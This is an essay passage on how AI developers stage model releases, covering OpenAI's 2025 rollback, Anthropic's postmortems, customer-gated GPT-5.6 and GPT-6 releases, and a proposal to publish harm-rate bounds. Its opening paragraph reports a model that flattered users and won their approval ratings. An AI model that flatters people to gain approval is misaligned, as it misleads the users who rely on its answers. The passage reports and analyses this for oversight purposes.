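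The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. A larger test would probably have produced the same result more precisely, because people often approve of flattery. A bandit algorithm that rewarded thumbs-up ratings would have moved traffic towards the worse model.

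Anthropic also releases changes to small "canary" groups first. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that sent 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers from August 5, 2025. An unrelated change on August 29 raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. The company's evaluations had not detected the poorer answers. An audit of unseen harm would need conversations that users haven't reported, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read them.

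These cases mostly concern quality problems, which users notice and complain about. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that even these problems can take weeks to detect. An instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing before its release in April 2026. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3 percent drop on one test, and removed the instruction four days after releasing it. For changes that might make the model less capable, the company promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it spreads further.

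OpenAI staged its 2026 releases mainly by customer. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the government was to approve access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time. About 20 vetted partners had the model until the US Commerce Department cleared a wider release in July, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users but not to free ones (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra went first to selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers, according to *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (Gulf News, 2026).

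Choosing early users this way may keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. But it creates the same problem as Manski's limited drug sales, because early users differ from later ones. A developer can't infer much about the harm rate among teenagers asking for health advice from the rate among security specialists, unless it can put a bound on how far the two rates differ.

Before a release, OpenAI tries to estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent conversations with the new model, as Williams and colleagues had done, and warned that real traffic changes over time. The system card for GPT-5.6 reports error rates on deliberately difficult tests, which OpenAI says do not represent average traffic. The company continues to monitor the same categories after launch. In September 2026, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 over security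 concerns, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

None of these documents gives a rule for what share of traffic a new model should get, or how much evidence it needs before the share rises. Anthropic's promise of gradual rollouts includes no percentages or durations. Manski wanted the FDA to calculate its sales limits from a stated welfare function, so that outsiders could follow the decision. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing the harm-rate bounds it used at each stage and the traffic share it chose based on them.
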